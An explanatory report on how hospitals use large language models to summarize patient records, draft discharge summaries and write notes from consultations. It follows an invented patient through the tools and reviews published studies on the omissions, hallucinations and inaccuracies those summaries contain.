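# Clinicians' Reliance on AI Summaries of Patient Records, and What the Summaries Lose

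## Patient records and the AI tools that condense them

Hospitals and clinics now use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarize long patient records and write up consultations. Clinicians read the resulting text, often sign it, and base decisions on it. How far they can rely on it depends on what the LLM omitted or changed from the record or conversation, and on whether anyone notices.

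A patient's electronic health record, which clinicians call the chart, holds notes by physicians, nurses and therapists, telephone messages, laboratory results, scan reports, medication and allergy lists, orders, and letters from other hospitals, many of them scanned. Almost every American patient now has one. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US hospitals with a government-certified record system rose from 9% in 2008 to 99% in 2024. By then, 91% of physicians had one too.

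### Why charts grow, and how clinicians cope

At a large Wisconsin health system, the median emergency patient in 2006 had 5 earlier notes on file, or about 1,700 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one patient in five had a chart longer than *Moby-Dick* (Patterson, Hekman and colleagues, 2024, *Call me Dr Ishmael*). Part of the growth is an artifact, because 2006 was the record system's first year and every chart started nearly empty. But the counts exclude laboratory and radiology reports and anything written by other organizations, so the full records are longer.

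Much of the text in patient records is repetition. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, an analysis of more than 100 million notes, found that over half of the text was duplicate, split evenly between the author's own earlier notes and other people's. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found that outpatient notes grew 60% longer between 2009 and 2018. By 2018, the median note in 38 of 46 specialties had more text identical to the patient's previous note than new text. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) report that residents (physicians in training) in one intensive care unit typed or dictated only 16% of the text in their daily notes, while 34% came from templates and 50% was copied.

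Clinicians have reasons beyond laziness to copy notes. Most of yesterday's note is still true today, and a dozen people may write about the same patient, each wanting a note that makes sense by itself. *Prevalence and Sources* describes duplication as a rational response to a documentation system poorly suited to the task. In the United States, notes must also support the level of service that the clinic bills for, which gives authors a reason to write more than a colleague would need. *AI for Clinicians*, a product page from Epic, the country's largest vendor of record software, lists a function that proposes that level from the visit's data, including free text.

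Clinicians have coped by working from condensed versions of the record. At a change of shift, the outgoing nurse or doctor gives a handover of perhaps a minute or two per patient. On rounds, a resident opens with one line, such as "71-year-old woman, day two after a bleeding ulcer." When the patient leaves, the hospital sends a discharge letter to a family doctor who will probably never see the hundreds of entries behind it. Before meeting a new patient, an emergency physician does a "chart biopsy", a quick search of the old notes for anything relevant to today's problem. In each case, a person selects what the next reader needs, and LLMs now do some of that selection.

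### Three kinds of tool

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who reads it | Permanent record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summary | The existing record, or a selected part of it | A short account, or an answer to a question about the patient | A clinician preparing for a visit, a shift or an admission | Usually not, unless someone pastes it into a note |
| Hospital-course summary | Notes and results from one hospital stay | A draft of the part of the discharge document that tells what happened | The discharging physician, then the family doctor and often the patient | Yes, once the physician has edited and signed it |
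| Ambient scribe | The sound of a consultation, sometimes with data from the chart | A draft clinical note, sometimes with orders attached | The clinician who held the consultation, then anyone who opens the chart | Yes, once the clinician has edited and signed it |

Epic builds chart summaries into its record software. Before an outpatient visit, its tool condenses recent notes and data from other organizations, with references to the notes where the details appear. Some hospitals have built their own tools. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's ChatEHR, a chat window inside the chart. The clinician picks the data sources and a time range, then types a question. The most common request is for a summary. Penn Medicine's Chart Hero, which was still in testing in January 2026, also searches images and scanned documents.

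In September 2026 OpenAI also introduced a link between ChatGPT and Epic charts. The industry analyst Heymann (2026) stresses that the link is read-only, so it puts no note, order or billing code into the chart. Clinicians can still copy ChatGPT's text from the screen into a note, and Stanford's monitoring of its own automated summaries includes how often people copy them.

AI drafts of the hospital course are also based on the chart, but they are meant to be added to it. Nurses' end-of-shift notes work in much the same way. The software drafts a note from what the nurse charted during the shift, and the nurse corrects it. Epic's *Nurses Save Time and Keep Families Connected Using AI* reports more than one million such notes at UNC Health in North Carolina since August 2024.

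An ambient scribe writes its note from speech, so a later reader who doubts the note can check it against the conversation only if the clinic has kept a recording or transcript. Before Epic released its own scribe in February 2026, hospitals using its software bought other companies' scribes, chiefly DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor.

One tool's output can also become another's input. Once a clinician signs an AI scribe's note, it becomes part of the chart, and later chart summaries draw on it. A mistake the clinician missed when signing can then reappear in a summary, even if the summary is faithful to the chart.

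### An invented patient and five terms

Doreen Pask, an invented patient, is 71 and has about 400 notes in her chart. Her allergy list includes "penicillin, reaction unknown." A scanned letter from 2011 describes the reaction. Her throat swelled after a dose of amoxicillin, a penicillin, and she needed epinephrine.

In 2024 an emergency physician saw a woman who had had slurred speech for an hour and wrote "possible TIA, migraine more likely." A TIA (transient ischemic attack) is a brief stroke-like episode. The physician started her on daily aspirin until a neurologist could settle the diagnosis, but the neurology appointment never took place.

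In the fall of 2026, Mrs. Pask spent four days in the hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer. A gastroenterologist stopped the aspirin, prescribed the acid suppressant pantoprazole at 40 mg twice a day, and took tissue samples from the ulcer to test for cancer and *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The laboratory had not reported the results when she went home.

Her allergy, doubtful diagnosis and pending result together affect her treatment. Common treatments for *H. pylori* include amoxicillin. Aspirin, which doctors often prescribe after a real TIA, can make an ulcer bleed again.

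Suppose an LLM drafts the account of her stay and doesn't mention the tissue samples. This is an omission, meaning clinically important information that is in the source but missing from the summary or note. The term refers only to missing text, not to a clinician's failure to act. An omission may well lead to such a failure, though, because a family doctor who knows of the stay only through the discharge letter has no reason to follow up on a result.

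A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the source supports, such as a claim that Mrs. Pask had a colonoscopy. An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the source, such as "pantoprazole once a day." Shah and colleagues use the same definitions when they check ChatEHR's summaries. Their examples are a procedure that appears nowhere in the record and a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

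An emphasis shift is a change in prominence, certainty, order or tone that alters what a reader concludes, even if all the facts are present. For example, a draft summary may turn "possible TIA, migraine more likely" into "history of TIA," or mention the tissue samples only in its last line, below a paragraph of dietary advice. The line between an emphasis shift and an inaccuracy is not sharp, and two careful graders could easily classify "history of TIA" differently.

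Automation bias, by contrast, is a reader's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to discount evidence against it. A doctor shows this bias by reading "history of TIA" in the summary and restarting the aspirin without opening the 2024 note. Another doctor shows it by following the summary even after Mrs. Pask says that it was probably a migraine.

### How widely clinicians use the tools

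The best national figures for the United States come from a survey that hospitals answered between April and October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed replies from 2,203 hospitals. They found that 77% used generative AI, the kind that produces text, and 61% had it inside the record system. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that a year earlier 31.5% had it in the record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year, so adoption grew more than hospitals had planned.

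Ambient scribes account for most of this, and 73% of hospitals use them. Hospitals also used AI to write discharge summaries for patients (34%), to summarize charts for nursing handoff (33%), and to summarize charts when a patient moves to another place of care (26%). The survey had no item for the summary a physician reads before a visit, which may be the most common kind.

The main evidence of how much clinicians use AI summaries comes from a vendor, Epic, which announced in February 2026 that clinicians were using its chart summary feature more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November 2025 figure. The company's count does not measure how often anyone read the summaries closely or opened the notes behind them. In August, Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reported that more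 than 300 health systems were using Epic's summaries and that the company had 43.7% of the acute-care hospital market.

Hospital adoption figures overstate how many clinicians use a tool. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) put scribe adoption among hospitals using Epic at 62.6% in June 2025, but it counted every hospital whose parent system had installed a scribe or was still installing one. Physicians themselves report lower use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% said they used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. The same share used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21%, though the overlap between the two groups is unknown.

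Clinicians use AI more where the software is available. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) summarizes a survey at 12 organizations that use Epic, in which 54% of physicians used AI to draft visit notes and 30% of nurses used it to summarize shifts or hospital stays. Those percentages may cover only clinicians who already use some AI, and the 12 organizations are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. Fewer than a quarter of the AI users surveyed agreed that they had been adequately trained to handle AI-generated content.

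### What the tools replace

Hardly anyone reads a patient's complete chart, so it is a poor standard for judging an AI summary. At 250 words a minute, the median emergency patient's notes from 2022 would take almost four hours to read. Patterson and colleagues point out that emergency physicians often take on three or more new patients an hour. That leaves about 20 minutes per patient for the examination, tests, treatment and paperwork, with a few minutes at most for the chart biopsy. A physician meeting Mrs. Pask under those conditions would look at the allergy list and the latest discharge letter, and very likely wouldn't open the 2011 letter or the 2024 emergency note.

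People also lose information when they write notes. Grattan and colleagues took 173 of the residents' intensive care notes and compared the copied passages with medication records, scan reports and orders. They found at least one error in 86% of the notes, and an average of about three per note. Of these errors, 61% were omissions, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The study covered only copied text from one unit, relied on a single reviewer, and did not establish which errors affected anyone's care. But it does show that clinicians' notes are not an error-free baseline for judging AI summaries, and notes like these are the source material for LLM summaries.

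Each AI tool should be compared with what clinicians would otherwise rely on. The alternative to a chart summary is a few minutes of skimming. For a drafted hospital course, it is whatever a tired resident writes on the day of discharge, and for a scribe's note, it is one the doctor types after the patient has left, partly from memory. Some evidence suggests that the AI version can be better. In a survey by Epic, 68% of users said that visit summaries drawing on other organizations' notes had shown them something new about a patient that they would not otherwise have found. However, Epic is a vendor surveying its own customers, and users cannot report what a summary left out.

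Checking a summary against the full chart is still worthwhile because it measures how much is missing, but it cannot show whether Mrs. Pask would be safer without the summary. Answering that question requires giving clinicians the same chart and the same few minutes, with and without the tool, and comparing what they miss. Even then, the two conditions differ in a way that matters for checking, because a physician who has skimmed the chart for three minutes knows that most of it is unread, while a fluent, finished-looking summary contains no such warning.

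## How a model turns a chart or a conversation into a summary

An LLM can summarize only the text that other software sends it. To produce a chart summary, that software selects part of the record, converts it into a form the model can process, and splits it if it is too long. An ambient scribe first transcribes the conversation. Information can be lost at every step, sometimes before the LLM writes anything, and the summary rarely shows where.

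### From chart to summary

Stanford has described ChatEHR, the chat window inside its charts, in unusual detail. In September 2025 the hospital opened it to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 1,075 of them completed the training in the first three months. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a web page by the project's developers, reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026. Duke has a similar tool called Scout, and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has one called CHIPPER.

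Suppose Mrs. Pask sees a new family doctor three weeks after her ulcer bled, and the doctor asks a tool built like ChatEHR to summarize her chart. By now the laboratory has reported that the tissue samples showed *H. pylori* and no cancer.

The doctor first picks data sources and a time range from a menu. ChatEHR's sources include notes, medication orders, laboratory results, diagnostic reports and records from other organizations. Shah and colleagues report that in the first three months, only a third of sessions used every type of data, and just over half included outside records. The choice can affect a diagnosis. One pilot user described a lymph node cancer that pathologists had been unable to classify after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found a diagnosis from another institution, which led the pathologists to a definite answer.

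Mrs. Pask's doctor selects notes and medication orders from the past year. This leaves out the 2024 emergency note and the doubt it recorded about her TIA. It also leaves out the laboratory's report, because the doctor did not tick diagnostic reports. The selection includes the discharge note, which describes the results as pending, as they were on the day she went home.

The summary doesn't show whether there are notes from outside its time window. The doctor knows the window was one year, but not whether it excluded anything important. If someone pastes the summary into a note, the next reader won't even know there was a window.

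ChatEHR's standing instructions tell the model that when it cannot answer a question, it should explain that the information may be missing from the data or fall outside the selected period. This helps a doctor who asks whether Mrs. Pask has ever had a stroke, but it does little for one who asks for a summary, because that request doesn't mention a particular fact the model could report missing. In about three-quarters of sessions, the user makes only one query and so never asks the follow-up question that might reveal an omission. Stanford chose the instructions from three versions by having a physician score answers to five questions about each of ten patients. The questions covered diagnosis, clinical findings and treatment plans, so the test did not show which version produced the most complete summaries.

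Next, the software fetches the selected data. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), an account by the system's engineers, explains that ChatEHR's first version used a reporting database that updated only once a night, so a summary could have missed a result from that morning. The engineers then tried adding live messages to the nightly data, found the combination hard to maintain, and settled on FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Some material, such as referral and transplant records, arrives in other formats and needs separate handling.

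Scanned documents are a larger gap. Shah and colleagues list them among the things users wanted once outside records became available. Without them, the 2011 letter about Mrs. Pask's throat swelling would not reach the model even if the doctor selected records from her whole life. The model would get only "penicillin, reaction unknown" from a recent note. A reader would reasonably conclude that nobody knows what happened, when the answer is in the chart as a scanned image.

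In some systems, the LLM retrieves the data itself. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected a model to a working hospital's record database and gave it search tools. On six tasks drawn from the work of an infection control team, the model consistently picked the right tools, and its results on simple tasks were nearly perfect. It did worse on a task that required calculations over time. Long, repetitive data could also exceed the amount of text the model could process at once.

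That limit is called the context window. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. About 75 English words make 100 tokens, so the 58,662 words of notes in the median Wisconsin emergency chart come to about 78,000 tokens. Stanford's longest records run to 20 million tokens. Only about 35% of ChatEHR queries in the first three months involved fewer than 120,000 tokens.

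ChatEHR uses a router, a program that chooses a model according to the length of the input. If the text is too long for the model's context window, the router splits it into chunks, sends them to the model in parallel, and assembles the responses. According to Stanford HAI, ChatEHR also makes separate model calls for medications, laboratory results and procedures. Splitting the text is better than cutting off the oldest notes because the model still processes every selected passage. But facts that matter in combination can end up in separate calls, and anything a response leaves out is unavailable when the software combines the responses.

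A year of Mrs. Pask's notes would probably fit in one window, but splitting the record by subject could still separate her aspirin from the reason for stopping it. Suppose a resident copied the 2024 diagnosis into the admission note as "TIA 2024," leaving out the word "possible." One model call processes the notes and returns a history of TIA. Another processes the medication orders and returns no current aspirin. The combined summary reads "History of TIA. Not on aspirin." A gastroenterologist stopped the aspirin on purpose, but a doctor who knows the usual treatment would take its absence for an oversight to correct.

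The model then has to select what belongs in the summary, given the patient and the purpose. The wording of the request is its main guide to the purpose. Stanford tried two fixed requests before building ChatEHR's chat window. With one, the model prepared ear, nose and throat specialists for new visits by pulling symptoms, medications, scan results and the reason for referral from a year of notes, and about two-thirds of its summaries were usable. With the other, it drafted nurses' shift summaries, and only one in eight was usable. The team had built that second request around an ideal note for patients with acute chest pain. The two pilots also used different data, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone. Still, the team concluded that clinicians who know the task have to refine the wording.

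A model asked to "summarize this patient's history" isn't told that Mrs. Pask's doctor may be about to prescribe amoxicillin, so it could reasonably cover her allergy in two words or leave it out.

Errors made in the writing itself are different because they appear on the page. Stanford's team reviewed summaries from the pilot by hand and found that most of the errors were events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or a misread plan, such as tests for a lung problem described as tests for a heart problem. A careful reader may doubt such a statement and look it up. ChatEHR's training video tells users to verify answers before relying on them, but at the time of the team's report the answers did not yet include automatic citations to the record.

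### How Stanford estimates errors

Shah and colleagues estimate that a ChatEHR summary contains 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies on average. The figures come from 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations between September 9 and December 1, 2025. About half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind. The averages were similar in a sample of 447 summaries from the July pilot, at 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies.

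No clinician read all these summaries against the charts. Software made the comparison in four steps:

1. It cuts the summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters, or about 80 words.
2. It converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. For each piece of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 of the most similar pieces of the record.
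3. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the piece of summary and the retrieved passages. It returns a yes or no on whether the passages support every clinically relevant fact, with an explanation of one or two sentences.
4. A second request sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies and rates the harm they could cause. It counts overstated certainty, such as "probable" turning into "definite," as an inaccuracy.

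The estimate can be too high or too low. Two hundred retrieved passages amount to at most 100,000 characters, or about 17,000 words, a small part of a long chart. If the support for a true statement lies elsewhere in the record, the judge may count the statement as a hallucination. A false statement can pass if an outdated or mistaken note supports it and the correction is not among the retrieved passages. If one piece of the summary contains several errors, an explanation of one or two sentences may not list them all.

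These checks cannot count omissions, because the software only checks whether the record supports each statement in the summary. A summary that said only "The patient is a 71-year-old woman" would score zero hallucinations and zero inaccuracies. Methods that try to count omissions require someone to decide first which facts are important enough to belong in the summary.

Mrs. Pask's doctor might receive the following text:

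> 71-year-old woman, recent admission for bleeding gastric ulcer. History of TIA. Not on aspirin. Taking pantoprazole 40 mg twice a day. Penicillin allergy, reaction unknown. Biopsy results pending.

The notes and orders that the doctor selected support every statement in the summary, so it would get a perfect score if checked against those alone. Shah and colleagues describe checking against the full record, which could expose the pending results and the missing "possible" if the right passages are among the 200. That check still would not reveal the throat swelling, which is in a scan, or the reason for stopping the aspirin, which the summary does not mention.

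We cannot expect users to fill this gap. ChatEHR lets users rate its answers, but only about 5% have given feedback, and a doctor who doesn't know about the 2011 letter has no reason to give a low rating to an answer that omits it.

### From conversation to note

An ambient scribe records the consultation and transcribes it, labelling each speaker. An LLM then arranges the content under the headings of a note template, such as history, examination, assessment and plan. The clinician edits the draft and signs it.

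A transcript leaves out part of a consultation. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, which presents a 2026 review of 27 articles, lists facial expressions, gestures and emotional state. epocrates' *AI scribes capture the words, but can miss the meaning* (2026), a synopsis of the same review, adds silences and sounds such as "um" and "uh-huh." Suppose Mrs. Pask's doctor asks whether she takes ibuprofen, a painkiller that can cause ulcers. She looks at the floor for several seconds and answers, "Not really." The transcript keeps only her words, which the note may turn into "denies ibuprofen use." Nobody has measured how often such losses matter. Only 13 of the 27 articles were empirical studies, and the review's account of the risks relies mostly on editorials and opinion pieces.

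The same review also found that patients may hold back about drug use, domestic violence or mental health when they know that AI is processing the conversation. Even a perfect transcript would then lack that information.

Examination findings are missing too unless the clinician speaks them aloud. If a doctor presses on Mrs. Pask's abdomen, finds no tenderness and says nothing, the scribe has nothing to write down. Many clinicians therefore narrate their examinations, and some patients like learning what the doctor is listening for. But Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a professor of colon and rectal surgery who is also chief AI officer at Fairview Health Services in Minnesota, told Good Morning America that narration can be insensitive when a patient is already frightened and uncomfortable. Clinicians can instead type the findings in afterward. The examining doctor can notice that findings are missing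 from the draft, but a later reader cannot tell whether the doctor skipped the examination or did not narrate it.

A summary can just as easily lose a doctor's reasons. A doctor who suspects a bleed and asks about black stools rarely tells the patient why, so the transcript contains the question and the answer but not the suspicion.

Transcription introduces its own errors. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), reprinted from *The New York Times*, describes a small 2024 study of four transcription programs, all of which were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Scribes can also confuse speakers, especially when more than two people are in the room. If Mrs. Pask's daughter mentions taking aspirin every day and the software attributes the remark to her mother, the note will list aspirin among Mrs. Pask's medications, where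 it will look as reliable as any other entry.

The summary is then more likely to include information that fits the template's headings. According to the University of Edinburgh, AI summaries tend to prioritize clinical information over patients' own accounts of their illness. The drafts are still longer than the notes clinicians write themselves, epocrates reports, so the signing clinician has more text to check.

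Unlike the reader of a chart summary, that clinician was present for the whole consultation and can check the draft against memory, but memory fades. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians to check every draft within a time that allows a meaningful review. A doctor who signs twenty notes at the end of the day can check most of them only against a vague memory, unless the recording is still available.

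### What happens to the recording

The recording and transcript of a visit often aren't available for long. UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days, and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90, according to the Oman Observer article. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. Penn Medicine deletes them after a short time and does not save them in the chart. NHS England's guidance lets an organization delete both the recording and the transcript once a clinician has signed the summary as accurate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool.

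Vendors' settings vary more widely. Commure's *Data Retention Policy* sets a six-year retention period for audio, transcripts and generated notes. Jane, which sells software to clinics, lets each clinic keep recordings indefinitely, delete them after a set number of days, or delete them as soon as the software has produced a draft. The last setting deletes the audio before the clinician can compare the draft with it.

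There are good reasons to delete the recording of a medical consultation, because it is extremely sensitive and most of it has no bearing on care. But if Mrs. Pask reads in her note six months later that she takes aspirin every day, neither she nor the doctor can establish who said so without the recording.

Patients' access to recordings is limited even before deletion. UCSF treats the recording as a temporary aid rather than part of the medical record, so it doesn't give patients a copy. It also generally doesn't let them make their own. In England, patients have a legal right to request the audio and transcript while these exist, and NHS England tells organizations to pause deletion when they receive a request. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that American health systems still have to decide which transcripts, drafts and technical logs belong to the legal medical record.

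### Summaries of condensed notes

Because signed scribe notes go into the chart, a chart summary may condense text that an LLM has already condensed. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how losses could add up.

Suppose a consultation contains 100 important facts, and each tool keeps 90% of such facts when tested on original material. The scribe's note then has 90 facts. If the chart summary keeps 90% of those, 81 remain. A third stage at the same rate, such as a referral letter based on the summary, would leave about 73.

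The figure of 81 assumes independence, meaning that a fact's survival at the first stage has no bearing on its chances at the second. Real tools are unlikely to work that way, as these alternatives show:

| Illustrative assumption | Facts remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Losses at the two stages are independent | 81 |
| Both tools tend to drop the same 10 facts | 90 |
| Each tool drops a different 10 facts | 80 |
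| The second tool keeps only 70% of facts from condensed text | 63 |
| Each fact is in two notes, condensed independently, before the summary | 89 |

Two tools built on similar models may well leave out the same kinds of information. If so, the second stage removes little of what the first kept, which reduces the total loss, but the process consistently omits important facts that both tools rank too low. For example, it might drop a remark explaining why a patient stopped taking a drug every time such a remark appears.

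The 63 reflects a different failure. A doctor's paragraph about a doubtful diagnosis gives a model several cues that the doubt matters. After one round of summarizing, the doubt may be a single word, "possible," which is much easier to drop. The second tool's 90% came from tests on full-length notes and may not apply to text that has already been condensed.

When a fact appears in two notes, the summary can recover it from one if it has been lost from the other. The duplicated text that makes charts long therefore also serves as a backup, unless both notes copied the fact from the same faulty source. When Leung, Coristine and Benis reviewed the research in *AI Scribes in Health Care* in August 2025, it was still unknown whether AI scribes would add to that repetition or reduce it.

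## What chart and hospital-course summaries leave out

Physicians who check LLM summaries against patient records usually find more missing facts than invented ones. Published rates vary widely, partly because the tools differ and partly because some reviewers read every note from a hospital stay while others saw none of the chart.

### Omissions from a single note

The simplest test, reported in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), used one note per patient. GPT-4 turned clinicians' notes from 100 visits to the emergency department at the University of California, San Francisco, into discharge summaries. The notes typically ran to about 800 words and the summaries to 235. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with its note, and a senior physician settled disagreements they couldn't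 resolve. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors.

The model dates from June 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to a 2026 tool. The experiment itself also caused many of the hallucinations. UCSF had removed identifying details from the notes, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled a gap with a guess. One guess was the most dangerous error in the study, a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke" for a patient who had a migraine. In another 11 cases, GPT-4 added specialist appointments that nobody had arranged. Without the guesses at removed text and the unsupported follow-up advice, 47% of the summaries would have been free of errors.

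The omissions are harder to attribute to the experiment. The reviewers listed 64, including 18 examination findings, such as a heart murmur, a cut, or a normal abdomen that made a serious cause less likely. Eight were scan results, seven were symptoms, and seven concerned care in the department, such as a specialist's visit. Two summaries left out allergies, one left out a report of a suspicious injury, and another left out a stroke alert the staff had called.

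GPT-4 left these facts out even though the software sent it the full text of each note, which fitted easily into its context window. None of the facts were outside a date range or in an unread scan. A tool can therefore omit important information even if every earlier step works.

### How physicians' own summaries compare

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a UCSF study, compared an LLM's omissions and other errors with those of physicians. For each of 100 hospital stays lasting three to six days, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a hospital-course summary from all the notes before discharge. Twenty-two senior physicians rated the LLM's version and the original physician's without knowing which was which. They included family doctors and nursing-home physicians, who usually receive such documents. For each stay, two hospitalists (physicians who specialize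 in inpatient care) also checked both versions against the notes for errors.

The reviewers had no overall preference, and the two versions scored almost the same for quality, 3.67 for the LLM and 3.77 for the physicians on a five-point scale. But the LLM made more errors:

| Average per hospital course | LLM | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
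| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential for harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Most of the difference comes from omissions, which were twice as common in the LLM's text as in the physicians'. Both harm scores are below 1, the level of passing distress or inconvenience. On average, an LLM error was no more dangerous than a physician's, so the LLM's higher overall score probably reflects its larger number of errors. Reviewers judged that 11 errors, six by the LLM and five by physicians, could cause permanent harm or worse. Ten of the 11 were omissions.

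Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may not be mistakes. A doctor writing a discharge summary may know about a phone call or a late change of plan that nobody recorded, and a reviewer who has only the notes would count any mention of it as unsupported. The study also excluded hospital stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes (about 23,000 words), so it did not test summaries of the longest records.

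A Dutch hospital obtained a similar result with a commercial tool. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's hospital-course drafting tool, which ran on GPT-4o, on 292 discharges from one week in April 2025. The LLM's summaries averaged 124 words, and the physicians' averaged 204. Clinicians who did not know the source of each summary rated the LLM's less complete, equally correct and more concise than the physicians'.

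The total scores were the same, a median of 14 out of 15, because the LLM's advantage in conciseness offset its disadvantage in completeness. That scoring gives a wordy paragraph the same weight as a missing treatment plan. Both reviewers said they would trust the summary in routine care for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the LLM's. Both rejected nine of the LLM's summaries and none of the physicians'.

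Twenty of the LLM's summaries, or 6.8%, scored two or lower out of five for completeness. Ten of them left out the clinical course, which is the main thing a hospital-course summary should contain. Nine left out the management plan, and seven left out further tests.

Other comparisons had different results. In *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries*, also from a Dutch academic hospital, 42 physicians wrote summaries of 50 records and 10 others compared them with an LLM's. The two sets did not differ significantly in completeness or correctness, and this time the LLM's were less concise. Physicians took seven minutes per summary and the LLM about 16 seconds. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians at NYU Langone were asked to edit hospital courses to meet a quality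 standard, and they changed less of the LLM's text than of their colleagues'. By contrast, *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* reports that three evaluators preferred human summaries of 20 pediatric orthopedic cases, especially their descriptions of how the accident happened.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found 12 factual errors in clinicians' summaries of simulated family-practice records and 11 in the AI's. One AI summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control," when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well. A clinician's summary had a significant omission.

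These studies used different models, instructions and records, so they do not show whether LLMs or physicians write better summaries. The two Dutch results suggest that completeness depends partly on how short the software makes the summary.

### Stanford's MedAgentBrief

Stanford developed a hospital-course tool, MedAgentBrief, that works through the notes in stages. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe three steps:

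1. The model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last daily progress note.
2. It then works through the remaining progress notes in date order. At each one, it adds important information to the draft and tags each new statement with the note it came from.
3. It checks the draft for statements that the notes do not support. The software then turns the tags into citations.

Before using the tool in a hospital, the team tested it on the records of 30 patients. Senior physicians picked three facts per patient that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment, or an appointment to remove a skin cancer. When GPT-4o received all the notes with a single request, its summaries contained 48% of these facts. With the three steps, they contained 65%, still leaving out about a third. Every model the team tried did better with the steps, but at a higher cost.

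Contradictions were less common than omissions in every system, at 10% to 25%. For example, one summary described a patient as starting the blood thinner apixaban, when the patient had switched to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux. A later doctor reading the summary would not learn that the patient had taken a blood thinner before, or think to ask why it was changed.

Eleven hospitalists on a 24-bed unit used MedAgentBrief, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from August 1 to October 11, 2025. Each night the software drafted a summary for every patient and emailed it to the physician, who could use, edit or ignore it. It produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of the final documents. They gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2.

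The physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the 100 summaries, even without editing. They saw potential for mild harm in 11, though they thought it unlikely in nine of those. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* mistakenly gives the mild-harm figure as 21, which would bring the total to 110.

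The case rated as moderate harm shows how an omission can make a true statement misleading. The draft stated that a patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and changed to oral ones. It did not mention that the patient had already completed a nine-day course, or that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could mistake the tablets for the rest of the treatment and stop them after a few days. Two investigators reviewed the case, however, and concluded that it posed no risk.

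Some missing facts were never available to the model. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many concerned events after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology data stored outside the notes. A draft could omit Mrs. Pask's tissue samples for this reason if no physician mentioned them in a note. A later draft or a connection to the laboratory system might help, but a better model would not.

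In other cases, the model had the information but gave it too little weight. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers' finding that drafts often left out discharge plans for stable chronic conditions, conveyed some diagnostic doubts incompletely, and underemphasized some details. The researchers considered these omissions identifiable during review, but they could only know about the ones physicians had identified.

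The 100 summaries were the ones physicians commented on, not a random sample. They included 88 of the 219 drafts physicians used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. If physicians tended to reject the worst drafts, the true error rates are higher than the reported ones. The reported rates may be about right, though, if the drafts went unused because physicians hadn't opened the email.

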